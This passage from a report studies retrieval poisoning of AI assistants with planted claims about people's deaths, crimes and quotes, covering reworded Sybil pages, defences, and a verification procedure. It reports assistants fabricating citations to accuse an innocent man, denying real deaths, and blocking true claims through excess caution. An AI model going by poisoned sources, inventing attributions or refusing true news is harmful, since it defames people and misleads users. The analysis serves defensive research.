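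The scores are also the weak point for questions about private people. A model can reject the Einstein statement because it has information about earlier winners of the prize. It has no comparable information about whether an unknown accountant was convicted of fraud. Accountants are sometimes convicted of fraud, so the statement looks plausible whether or not it is true.

Another alternative to voting is to remove each page in turn and see whether the answer changes. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with a search tool trained to rank false passages lower. The attack success rate was zero in every completed test that included the page-removal step, but the study used fairly simple falsehoods and did not try the attack from *PoisonedRAG*. In the main experiments, the method removes only one page per question. When five pages make the same accusation, removing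 any one of them may not change the answer. The method also makes a genuine death notice look suspicious if no other page reports the death, because removing the notice changes the answer.

Researchers tested all these methods mainly on general-knowledge questions, so their success rates may not hold for questions about people.

### Signs of a common origin

People who investigate websites also look beyond the claim itself, commonly at the age of a site's web address, text shared between sites, bursts of publication, and citations that lead back to one another. Any of these can reveal a careless attacker, but they also appear on genuine sites.

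A site set up last week to report a death deserves more suspicion than one with years of ordinary local news. Attackers can get around this by buying an expired domain with a respectable history, which Google's spam policies have listed as a spam practice since March 2024. They can also post on an established platform, as Stoner did when he edited Wikipedia. A rule against new sites would also exclude a recently founded local paper or a memorial page made by the dead person's family.

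Copied sentences are the easiest sign of common control to measure, but an attacker can easily avoid them. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) had a language model write groups of six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. A filter that looked for shared words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the reworded groups.

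Comparing meaning instead of words worked better but caused false alarms. At one setting, the filter caught 98.6% of the reworded groups but also flagged 12.1% of pairs of genuine passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 85.8% of the groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the genuine pairs. Ten genuine pages on one topic make 45 pairs, so on average the looser setting would flag about five of them and the stricter one just under one.

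Rewording also made the attack more effective. When a model was given six planted passages, two that supported the right answer and two fillers, it gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time if the planted passages were copies and 22.8% if they were reworded. This fits SearchGEO's finding that apparently distinct sources influence a model more than copies do. Copies still did damage. With them, the model answered correctly only 16.4% of the time and otherwise mostly abstained or gave some other wrong answer. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition, but that training was aimed at copies, so it may not help with reworded pages.

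Genuine outlets often share text. Small newspapers print stories from news agencies, minority-language outlets translate them, and a family may place the same death notice in three papers. An assistant should count such copies as one source, which keeps the information and removes only the false impression of agreement. GuardRAG and CoordGuard delete all the copies, which explains much of their loss of accuracy.

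A burst of unfamiliar sites publishing the same accusation within an hour may be working from one script. An attacker can hide the burst by spreading the pages over several weeks or putting false dates on them. Real deaths and arrests also produce bursts, so a rule against them would suppress true news just when people are searching for it. The order of publication is often more useful than the speed. If every later report depends on the first, their reliability depends on how the first site got its information.

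Following the links can reveal a citation loop, in which several pages cite only one another, as Stoner's did. An attacker can hide the loop by citing unnamed officials, as the WKNA49 story did, or by forging an institution for the other pages to cite. But a claim that traces back to a single outlet may still be true. For example, the only journalist in court may be a local reporter whose article every national story cites. Those stories then count as one source, and the reader has to judge whether that source is reliable.

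These signs tend to occur together on small genuine sites. A community news site in a minority language may have a new address, reprint agency stories, publish several items at once and cite the only other outlet in its language. A score that adds up the four signs would count the site's small size four times, which repeats the mistake of counting dependent pages as if they were independent. Automated filters may make this worse, and Quan and colleagues warn that one such filter, RAGSentinel, may be less reliable for users from communities whose languages have little digital text.

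In the calculation at the start of this section, a small chance of common authorship removes most of the value of agreement between pages. This suggests that an assistant should treat similar pages as one origin until it has evidence that they are separate. Good evidence would be a named reporter who attended the hearing, an original interview, or details that the other pages couldn't have supplied. This rule protects the accused person without discarding the only local report of a real event. The quality of each origin then matters more than the number of pages, and an origin can be weak because outlets that would normally cover the event haven't.

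### What search engines can do

A search engine has access to more of a page's history than an assistant that receives ten results. It may have a record of when it first found the page, how the site has changed and which other sites link to it. It can also act before the model receives any results.

In June 2021, after the New York Times articles about online slander, Google announced extra protection for people it called "known victims". People could already ask Google to remove pages from sites that charge for taking posts down. Under the new policy, once someone had made such a request about one site, Google would automatically rank similar sites lower in searches for that person's name.

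This measure suits accusations that multiply across sites because Google doesn't have to decide whether each one is true or prove that the pages share an author. One report from the victim can affect many sites, including ones that copy the accusation later. An assistant that relies on Google's ranking may benefit too.

The protection has gaps. The victim has to discover the accusation and report it, and the original description doesn't cover fake news sites that don't charge for removals. The pages also stay online. ChatGPT mostly retrieves pages from outside Google's top results, so a lower Google ranking may do little for someone whose accuser appears in ChatGPT.

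Google's response to the manipulation of AI answers in 2026 is less well documented. In *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*, Myle reports that Google described changes to its spam policy as "clarifications" of existing rules. AI Overviews began to leave out obvious self-promotion and add more uncertainty warnings to medical and financial advice, but they still cited manipulative sources. Myle gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted in the article, compared Google's efforts to "playing whack-a-mole", because marketers move to subtler methods when Google penalises obvious ones.

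A filter for self-promotion could have caught Germain's page about himself. It would be much less useful against a false accusation, because accusers usually write about someone else. Warnings on medical and financial answers wouldn't help the accused person either. The 2021 policy was designed for ordinary search results, but it comes closer to what a victim of planted accusations needs.

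## How can a reported death, an alleged crime or a quotation be checked?

One reliable record can settle a claim that a dozen web pages leave open. The most useful is usually the primary record, a document or recording created as a direct result of the event, such as a death registration, a court file or a full video of a speech. Checking a claim about a person mostly means working out what evidence would exist if the claim were true, and which of that evidence an attacker couldn't have made.

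| Claim | Easy for an attacker to make | Hard for an attacker to make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | An obituary page, a forged screenshot, an AI image | A statement on the family's or employer's own long-standing channel, a registration, a report by an outlet that spoke to relatives or officials |
| Crime | A complaint post, a mugshot, a PDF that looks like an indictment | An entry on the court's own website, a report by a journalist who attended the hearing |
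| Quotation | A quote card, a press release, a short edited clip | A full recording from the event's host, an official transcript, recordings by other people in the room |

A checker has to get a primary record from whoever keeps it, because a copy of an indictment on the accuser's website isn't independent evidence. In March 2026, during a rumour that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died, an X account called "The Kremlin" shared what looked like a screenshot of a post from his office calling his status "unconfirmed". Tuquero (2026) checked the office's real account for PolitiFact's *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* and found that it had posted an announcement from the National Security Council that day, but nothing about his status.

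### Deaths

Relatives, doctors, police and funeral directors usually learn of a death first, so the earliest good evidence is a statement from one of them. The death is registered later, and an assistant can rarely read the record. Anyone can order a copy of a death certificate in England and Wales, but an assistant can't get one during a conversation. Most users can't see the most recent three years of the US government's file of deaths. The file also contains mistakes, because the Social Security Administration wrongly records thousands of living people as dead each year. To check a death from last week, an assistant therefore depends on families, officials and the news outlets that have spoken to them.

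Evidence that someone is alive counts only if it dates from after the alleged death. On February 28, 2026, an X user posted a video, claiming it showed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, alive and addressing the world "just now." Payne (2026), in *Iranian Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei Did NOT Address The World*, traced the video to a speech broadcast on February 11. An airstrike had killed Khamenei that same day, February 28. Iranian state media confirmed his death on March 1, according to Full Fact's *Fake image showing Ayatollah Ali Khamenei buried in rubble circulates online*, so official confirmation can take a day even for a national leader.

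The false rumour of Netanyahu's death shows what good evidence of life looks like. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days. On March 15 he posted a video of himself in a café, which sceptics called a deepfake. Tuquero found that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit and that the room matched a video from September 2025. The café's pictures are the stronger evidence, because faking the visit would have required its owners to join in, whereas a forger could have copied the room from the older video. Tests with software were less conclusive. One detection company found no sign of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

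A model's memory is also unusually little help in checking a reported death. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model what basis it had for judging a final set of 240 false claims about events after its training cutoff. The model reported remembering specific facts for one claim. General knowledge was enough to refute 122, such as a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. Nine matched a familiar conspiracy pattern, and the model had no reliable basis for judging the other 108, the group where a false report of a recent death usually belongs. These counts are approximate because they come from the model's reports about itself.

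### What silence is worth

When no major outlet mentions a reported death, the lack of coverage may be strong evidence against the report or almost none, depending on how likely those outlets would be to cover that person's death.

Suppose the odds that a president died yesterday were 1 to 1,000 before we searched. We then find planted pages that, taken at face value, are 10 times as likely to appear if the president died as if the president is alive. They raise the odds to 1 to 100. But no major outlet has reported the death. If the president had died, the chance of no such report within a day might be 1 in 1,000. If the president is alive, the absence of reports is practically certain. That absence therefore divides the odds by 1,000, to 1 to 100,000.

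If a private person died, the chance that no major outlet would report it might be 98%. With the same starting odds and the same pages, finding no such report lowers the odds that the person has died from 1:100 to about 1:102.

| Situation | Chance of silence if the person died | Pages and silence together multiply the odds by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President, after a day | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| President, after ten minutes | 90% | 9 |
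| Former regional politician, after a day | 30% | 3 |
| Private person, after a day | 98% | 9.8 |

The percentages are illustrative, but the break-even point can be calculated. If the pages favour a claim of death 10 to 1, a lack of reports from major outlets cancels that evidence only if those outlets would have reported at least 90% of such deaths by then.

An assistant also can only infer that the press is silent from its own search, which may miss reports. If it hasn't searched, it has no evidence of silence. Suppose the search misses existing coverage 5% of the time. The chance of finding nothing after a president's death is then 0.1% plus 5% of the remaining 99.9%, or about 5.1%. Finding nothing therefore divides the odds of a death by about 20 instead of 1,000, and together with the pages it only halves them. A second search with different wording, or a look at the front pages of a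 few large outlets, restores much of the lost evidence.

For a private person, the checker can search a source that would be more likely to report the death. If a town's newspaper carries notices for 60% of local deaths, finding no notice there divides the odds that the person has died by 2.5. That is modest evidence, but much stronger than finding no report from the BBC.

### When assistants deny true news

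On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) documents that when X users asked Grok about a video of the shooting, it replied that the video was edited or staged and that Kirk was "fine and active as ever". According to Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, Grok noted in one reply that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, and still described it as a meme, so missing evidence doesn't explain all of these replies.

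Grok's replies seemed to reflect by the next morning that someone had shot Kirk, but they remained inconsistent. CBS News found a dozen from that day that described Kirk as alive, and others that called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax". The X bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, also posted that day that Kirk was still alive. It described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on his death was fabricated. Perplexity responded that the bot lacked improvements made to its other products, and later removed it from X. These errors don't show how often either company's main product would have been wrong, because reporters were looking for failures and found them in bots that reply to social media posts.

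American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Hours later, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise and that sensational claims probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google got it right.

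Explanations of the ChatGPT error differ. Wired called it expected behaviour for a model whose training had ended in September 2024. Marcus found the problem gone a couple of hours later and inferred that OpenAI had patched it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on January 5 after searching the web, and concludes that the product is inconsistent about when it searches. That would explain both later results without a patch, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Perplexity's false denial apparently came partly from a filter against abuse. The company's spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which reduced the computing effort spent on it.

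Grok called a genuine video of Netanyahu in a café AI-generated. Asked whether it was sure, Grok answered "100% sure", because no such event existed "or was reported anywhere", as Amin (2026) reports on the Indian news site NewsX. The lack of reports was poor evidence, because Netanyahu had only just posted the video. Grok's other reason, quoted by NDTV, was that the post it was replying to described the video as unreleased AI technology. Someone can therefore get an assistant to call a genuine video fake by labelling it as fake, just as they can get it to repeat a planted claim. Grok also called a second video AI-generated, and the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, replied that he had been at the meeting it showed, according to NDTV.

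Fake pictures can make a true event look doubtful. AI-made images of Maduro's arrest spread within hours of the event. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* traced one to a Google image tool through its invisible watermark. A fabricated picture of Khamenei's body in the rubble also appeared after he died. An assistant that finds a picture is fake should disregard it as evidence and check separately whether the event happened.

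AI assistants sometimes deny a death out of carelessness rather than suspicion of the reports. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all named Francis as the current pope, according to the EBU and BBC, although he had died on April 21. Copilot gave that date in the same answer, so checking the answer for contradictions would have caught its error.

Models may also distrust a true report because of the type of journalism. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four models, without web access, whether genuine news articles were fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment news fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 did so by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the articles in a sober style made little consistent difference, so tone alone doesn't explain the result. In a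 sample of the errors, models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. This matters for deaths because celebrity sites sometimes report them first. Lai notes that TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 almost an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

### Crimes

An alleged crime has several stages, and each leaves a different record.

| Stage | What it establishes | Where to check |
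| --- | --- | --- |
| Accusation | Someone made the allegation | The accuser's statement or a police report |
| Arrest | Police detained the person on suspicion | A police or jail record |
| Charge | A prosecutor formally alleged a specific offence | The charging document and the court's list of filings |
| Conviction | The person pleaded guilty or a court found them guilty | The judgment |
| Appeal | The conviction stands or falls | The appeal court's decision |

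A source that confirms one stage of a criminal case doesn't confirm the next. Maduro's capture is beyond dispute, but AAP reports that he has pleaded not guilty to the drug and weapons charges, which leaves him accused but not convicted. Being called a "person of interest" means even less than being arrested, because police may use the term merely for someone they want to talk to. According to CBS News, Google's AI Overview gave Hunter Kozak that label after Kirk's death. Kozak had asked Kirk the last question before the shooting, and the FBI was looking for someone else.

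In a more serious accusation that week, Grok named Michael Mallinson as the alleged shooter and cited "verified reports" from CNN, the New York Times and Fox News. NewsGuard found that none of them had reported this. Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto at the time. A respected outlet's name is not evidence until the checker has found the article. Looking for the three articles would have been enough to stop this accusation.

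The latest stage of a criminal case matters as much as the highest stage it reached. A British court quashed Peter Sullivan's murder conviction after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. Articles from before that ruling that call him a convicted murderer were accurate when published but are now wrong. A checker who finds a conviction therefore has to look for a later appeal, and one who finds an arrest has to look for dropped charges or an acquittal.

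Court files are often hard to get. American federal courts charge for online access to theirs, while state courts run separate systems of varying quality. German courts usually remove names from the judgments they publish, and England has no public register of convictions that anyone can search. Courts may also seal or erase a record. Failing to find a file therefore seldom proves that an accusation is false, but it does leave the accusation unsupported, which is a good reason not to repeat it.

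### The right person

A genuine record can still be about someone else. This is a particular risk with court files, because an attacker can link to the real conviction of someone with the same name, and checking that the document is authentic won't reveal the mismatch.

Suppose 600 adults in a country share a name. If a court file gives only that name, each of them has a 1 in 600 chance of being the person it concerns, so a match is nearly worthless. If the file also gives a birth year shared by one adult in 60, about ten candidates remain. If it adds a home town with 1% of the population, the expected number of other matches falls to about 0.1, which makes a match on all three details fairly good. An occupation or middle name would improve it further.

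The calculation assumes that people with the same name are spread evenly, which is not true of families. A father and son may share a name, a town and even an employer, so a birth date identifies someone better than an address does. The details must also come from a source other than the page making the accusation, since its author could have copied them from the target's public profile.

### Quotations

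AI assistants commonly alter quotations even when nobody has planted false information. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The share was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

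Each type of error the EBU and BBC found calls for a different check. ChatGPT attributed the words "stupid trade war" to Canada's then prime minister, Justin Trudeau, who had actually called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had shortened this in their reports, so reading more coverage would only have reinforced the mistake, but the recording shows what he said. In another answer, ChatGPT quoted a remark correctly but credited it to Volodymyr Zelensky instead of his economy minister. The cited article named the right speaker, so opening it was enough to find the error.

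If no recording exists, the next best guide is where the quotation first appeared. A real remark usually appears first at an identifiable event, in an interview or on the speaker's own account, while an invented one tends to appear first on a quote card or an unknown website, with no date or place. The speaker's account can't settle the question by itself, because people delete posts and deny things they said. A copy of the page that someone else archived at the time is better evidence. A translated quotation also needs to be traced to the original language, since two honest translators will choose different words.

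A remark supposedly made in private is the hardest to check. It may never have been recorded, so the lack of a recording proves little. Checking it then depends on who reported the remark and whether they could have heard it.

### What Wikipedia and newsrooms learned

Wikipedia faced the problem of planted claims twenty years before AI assistants did. In May 2005 an anonymous user created a biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor, saying he had once been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. It stayed up for four months. For most of that time, the only correction anyone made was to a misspelled word. The man who wrote it later said he had meant it as a joke for a colleague. Two other websites that had copied the article kept showing it for about three weeks after Wikipedia removed it.

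That December, Wikipedia adopted its policy on biographies of living persons. Editors must remove contentious material about a living person at once if it has no source or a poor one, without waiting for a discussion. If the person isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them. An allegation against a public figure needs several reliable sources. Wikipedia also presumes that anyone born within the past 115 years is alive until a reliable source confirms their death, and the policy can still apply for up to about two years after they die.

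An assistant could adopt most of these rules unchanged, but the presumption of life needs care. An encyclopedia can wait a day for a better source, while a user asking about a relative wants an answer now. If the assistant says the relative is alive based only on the presumption, it may deny a real death.

Wikipedia's editors may not use court records to support claims about living people, and must instead find a published source that discusses them. This seems to contradict the advice to look for primary records, but the rule makes sense for volunteers, who may confuse namesakes, misread a legal document or miss a later acquittal. Language models can make the same mistakes, so checking a specific report about an identified person against a court file is much safer than searching court files for anything under someone's name.

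News organisations generally want a death confirmed by someone in a position to know, such as a relative, a hospital or the police. Having several sources is not enough if none of them is in that position. In January 2011, after a gunman shot the American congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, NPR reported that she had died, based on two government sources. Other national outlets repeated the report while surgeons were still operating on her, and she survived. A call to the hospital would have been more useful than a third official source. Established outlets also make technical mistakes. In November 2020, Radio France Internationale accidentally published around a hundred obituaries it had prepared for people who were still alive, including Queen Elizabeth II. An obituary that gives no date, place or source for the death should be checked further, wherever it appears.

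Wikipedia and the press can also confirm each other's errors, a problem called circular sourcing. In 2009 Shane Fitzgerald, a student in Dublin, added an invented quotation to the Wikipedia article on the composer Maurice Jarre just after Jarre's death. Wikipedia's editors deleted it several times because it had no source, but newspapers in several countries had already copied it into their obituaries. It stayed there for about a month, until Fitzgerald told the newspapers. In the meantime, anyone could have restored the quotation to Wikipedia and cited a respected newspaper for it.

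Circular sourcing is easier to detect on Wikipedia than on most sites because Wikipedia keeps a public, time-stamped history of every edit. If a claim entered the article before the earliest press report that supports it, the press may have copied it from Wikipedia, and the two count as one source until someone finds an older source.

### Where checking works less well

Checking claims by search works better in some parts of the world than in others. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026), native speakers collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions, along with 400 true ones, and translated them all into eight languages. A model turned each claim into a search query, received five documents and decided whether they supported the claim. If it decided they did, another model would write an article based on the claim.

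The checking step cut the number of articles written about false claims by up to 53%. It also blocked many articles about true claims, almost all of which the model wrote without the check. Accuracy was highest for claims about the United States. For other regions, it was often highest when the search used the region's language, but it stayed low for searches in Igbo, a major Nigerian language with relatively little text online.

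Khan and colleagues suspect that the model rejected a claim whenever five documents failed to confirm it clearly. The calculation on silence shows why this would be an error. The first five results may not confirm a true report about a Nigerian official, so an assistant that treats missing confirmation as disproof will deny more true events in countries with less online coverage. Searching in the local language and under local spellings of the name helps. Where coverage remains thin, a lack of confirmation should count less against the claim.

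The study tested how models decide whether to write news articles, and most of its claims didn't concern a named person's death or conviction. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the shortage of searchable material in some languages will take longer to fix.

### A checking procedure

The steps below put the cheapest and most decisive checks first. Many questions about famous people will end at step 4.

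1. **State the claim neutrally.** Search for "Is [name] alive?" and not "When did [name] die?", and note the alleged date and place.
2. **Identify the person.** Find at least two details besides the name, from a source other than the page that makes the claim.
3. **List the traces.** Before reading further, decide what a true claim would have produced by now, who would hold it and in which language.
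4. **Go to the keeper of the record.** For a death, try the family, employer, funeral home or responsible authority. For a crime, try the court. For a quotation, try the full recording or transcript.
5. **Trace the reports.** If there is no accessible record, find the earliest report and how its author knew. Count pages with a shared origin once.
6. **Look for contrary evidence.** For a death, only evidence from after the alleged date counts.
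7. **Weigh the silence.** Ask how likely it would be if the claim were true. Test the search first by looking for another recent story from the same outlets.
8. **Look for later developments.** These include an acquittal, an appeal, a retraction or a correction.

The checker should stop and accept the claim once a record obtained from whoever keeps it matches the right person, or once two independent sources with first-hand knowledge agree, provided step 8 finds nothing that changes the answer. For a death, one first-hand source is often enough, because many real deaths are never confirmed by a second. The checker should stop and reject the claim if reliable evidence contradicts it, or if a true claim would almost certainly have been reported and a working search finds no reports.

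In every other case, the checker should abstain after trying each place listed in step 3. Searching further without a new place to look is risky, because in a data void it may return only more pages by the same author. With breaking news, the same search may find a hospital statement or a court filing two hours later, so the assistant should search again instead of repeating its earlier answer.

Nobody has tested this exact procedure on an assistant. It treats two common cases differently. Suppose the only report of a retired accountant's death is a notice from an established funeral home in her town, with her correct age and her husband's name. An assistant following the procedure would accept the report, even without newspaper coverage. Suppose instead that four complaint sites accuse her of fraud in the same words, and the local court's online records contain no case against her. The assistant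 would count the sites as one source with no known basis and abstain.

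## How should the answer be worded when the evidence is tainted?

An assistant that has checked an accusation and found nothing reliable behind it still has to tell the user something. Suppose a user asks whether Tamsin Vorley, an invented dentist, has a conviction for insurance fraud. The search finds four complaint sites that say she does, all in the same words. The assistant could respond in four ways:

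- Assert the claim: "Vorley has a conviction for insurance fraud."
- Attribute it: "Some sites say Vorley has a conviction for insurance fraud."
- Abstain: "I can't confirm whether Vorley has a conviction."
- Report the check: "I found no court record or news report of a conviction. The claim comes from four complaint sites with the same text and appears to be fabricated."

### The case for and against each answer

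An assistant is right to state a claim as fact when a court record or two independent first-hand reports support it. Users want a direct answer, and hedging about a proven conviction misleads them in the convicted person's favour. But if the evidence was planted, stating the claim as fact gives the attacker what they wanted. It also hides how weak the sources were, because the user sees a plain statement in the assistant's own words.

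Attributing a claim to its source keeps the answer literally true, and good journalism depends on it. In October 2015, the Wall Street Journal reported, partly from interviews with former employees, that the blood-testing company Theranos ran only a small share of its tests on the device it was famous for. A jury didn't convict the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud until January 2022. An assistant that mentioned only proven crimes could not have warned a patient who asked about the company in 2015, when a warning was most useful.

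Readers of that report knew who had published it and how the reporters had found out. "Some sites say" leaves out both, and the user may well imagine better sources than four complaint sites. Attribution is useful when it names the source and the basis for the claim, and that basis is good enough to take seriously. Adding "allegedly" to a weak claim doesn't add evidence for it or reliably protect the company from a lawsuit.

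Abstaining is honest when the search is inconclusive, and it keeps the assistant from endorsing a lie. But if the accusation is true, the user may trust someone they shouldn't. A bare "I can't confirm that" is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the assistant found nothing, found conflicting records, or won't discuss crimes at all, and a suspicious user will probably assume the worst.

Reporting the check tells the user the most and lets them repeat it. But if Vorley was convicted under a former name, the assistant has told the user that a real conviction is a fabrication. "Fabricated" also implies that someone made the claim up, and the assistant usually has much better evidence that a claim lacks support than that someone invented it. The assistant should use the word only when it has positive evidence of invention, such as a page that cites a court that doesn't exist.

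### Does hedging protect the person named?

People can come to think worse of someone without believing the accusation. Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) studied this in *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, which reports three experiments with newspaper headlines. In the first, participants rated political candidates after reading a headline about them that was an incriminating assertion, an incriminating question, a denial or a neutral statement. One of the incriminating questions asked whether a candidate was associated with a fraudulent charity.

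Headlines phrased as questions damaged the candidates almost as much as headlines phrased as assertions. Denials did less damage, but candidates in those headlines still came off worse than candidates in neutral ones. In the second experiment, crediting the headlines to a less trustworthy newspaper weakened the assertions more than it weakened the questions. An answer such as "It is unclear whether Vorley committed fraud" is much like the question headlines, and a warning that the sources are poor may not undo the damage.

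Corrections leave some of the damage in place too. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson reported three experiments in which participants read a damaging false claim about a politician. Those who also read a correction mostly accepted that the claim was false, but they still liked the politician less than people who had never seen the claim, even when the correction came immediately.

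Both studies used politicians and measured opinions soon after reading, so the effect on a private person's reputation over several months is unknown. They also compared people who had seen an accusation with people who hadn't. A user who asks about Vorley's conviction has already come across the claim, so refuting it probably adds little harm. But even a perfect refutation would introduce the accusation to a user who only asks for her opening hours.

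Experiments on AI answers have mostly measured whether users rely on them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with its answers less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Some participants still accepted wrong answers with both wordings.

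A long explanation can weaken a hedge. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. Wording that matched the model's confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

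Hedging therefore seems to give the person named only weak protection. It can make a user less likely to accept the accusation as fact, but the user has still read it next to the person's name, and in the headline experiments that was enough to lower opinions. None of these experiments tested an AI answer that accused a named person, so I can only guess that a hedge there would help the user's accuracy more than Vorley's reputation.

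### Matching the answer to the disagreement

The right wording also depends on why the sources disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, each with about nine real Google results. Two annotators labelled the kind of disagreement among the results, and a third reviewed the labels. Each kind has its own suitable response.

| Relation between sources | Questions | Suitable response |
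| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the newest answer, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source and answer from reliable ones |

With an ordinary prompt, models gave the right kind of response 59% to 68% of the time. When Cattan and colleagues named the type of conflict in the prompt, the rate rose by 24 percentage points on average. The models could evidently write the right kind of response but often failed to identify the conflict. Asking a model to classify the conflict before answering gained only 9 points, partly because even the best classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right just 65.3% of the time.

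Whether a court convicted someone is a matter of fact, but a model can easily mistake a planted accusation for a difference of opinion. It would then give a balanced summary, such as "Some sources describe Vorley as a respected dentist, while others report a fraud conviction." That approach works well for a question about fasting and diabetes, one of the examples in the study, but here it makes four copied posts look like one side of a debate.

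The advice in the "no conflict" row is worse. Cattan and colleagues count a page as part of a conflict only if it answers the question, and Vorley's staff page doesn't mention convictions. The four complaint sites agree and nothing contradicts them, so under this scheme there is no conflict and the assistant should answer directly, without expressing doubt. The scheme was not designed for coordinated falsehoods. Only five of its questions involved misinformation, and the published example is a wrong release date for a television season. For accusations against people, it needs another category for sources that agree but haven't been shown to have any basis for the accusation.

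The study also sampled 40 unsuitable responses from the best-performing model and found that they often hedged unnecessarily, expressing uncertainty or listing several answers where the sources supported one. An assistant that hedges this way about a well-documented death suggests to a grieving user that the death is in dispute.

These models were from 2024 and 2025, and another language model graded most of the responses (it agreed with human graders on 89 of 100). Current models may do better, but the misclassification problem comes from what the pages contain, so it doesn't depend on the model's age.

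### Why searching makes it harder to abstain

Search improves a model's accuracy on answerable questions but also makes it more likely to answer unanswerable ones. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They counted both "I don't know" and explicit expressions of uncertainty as abstention. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

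Two of their three types of unanswerable question have close equivalents in questions about people. One type contains a false premise, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?" or, if there was no conviction, "When was Vorley convicted?" Search lowered correct abstention on false-premise questions from 69.6% to 60.7%. The other type leaves out necessary information. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state, and "Was John Smith convicted of fraud?" doesn't specify which John Smith. With search, models handled only 22.0% of questions of this type correctly, so an assistant will often pick one John Smith and answer.

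Xie and colleagues sorted the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions into misleading pages, which supported some answer, and pages that signalled that no answer was possible. When the search returned only misleading pages, six models correctly abstained 16% to 20% of the time. When it returned only pages signalling that no answer was possible, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. The two conditions used different questions, so part of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

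Only 13% to 22% of the pages the searches found signaled doubt. The share is probably lower for private people, because so little is published about them. A statement by the victim could supply the missing signal if a search finds it. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents that signaled doubt to the collection for each question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the new documents ranked too low.

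Instructions worked better. Telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and giving them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases, which seems a good trade when the question is about an accusation. But even with examples, the models answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

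### Corrections that readers miss

An assistant may also know that a claim is false but correct it so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. The prompts included a false academic statement but asked for something else, such as search terms for an exam. The models pushed back in 65.3% of responses. In 29.4% of responses, they mixed pushback with agreement or praise, usually with the agreement first.

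The study then tested 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each participant rated the accuracy of a false statement on a five-point scale, read a model's response, and rated the statement again. The response used one of four styles: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback did, and the study doesn't explain why. The Chinese participants also had more education on average, so language may not be the reason for the difference.

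Even explicit refutations often failed to convince readers. English speakers who read one rated the false statement as inaccurate 46.7% of the time, and German speakers did so 43.8% of the time. With indirect pushback, the figure was about 29% for both groups. The responses averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three of those lines.

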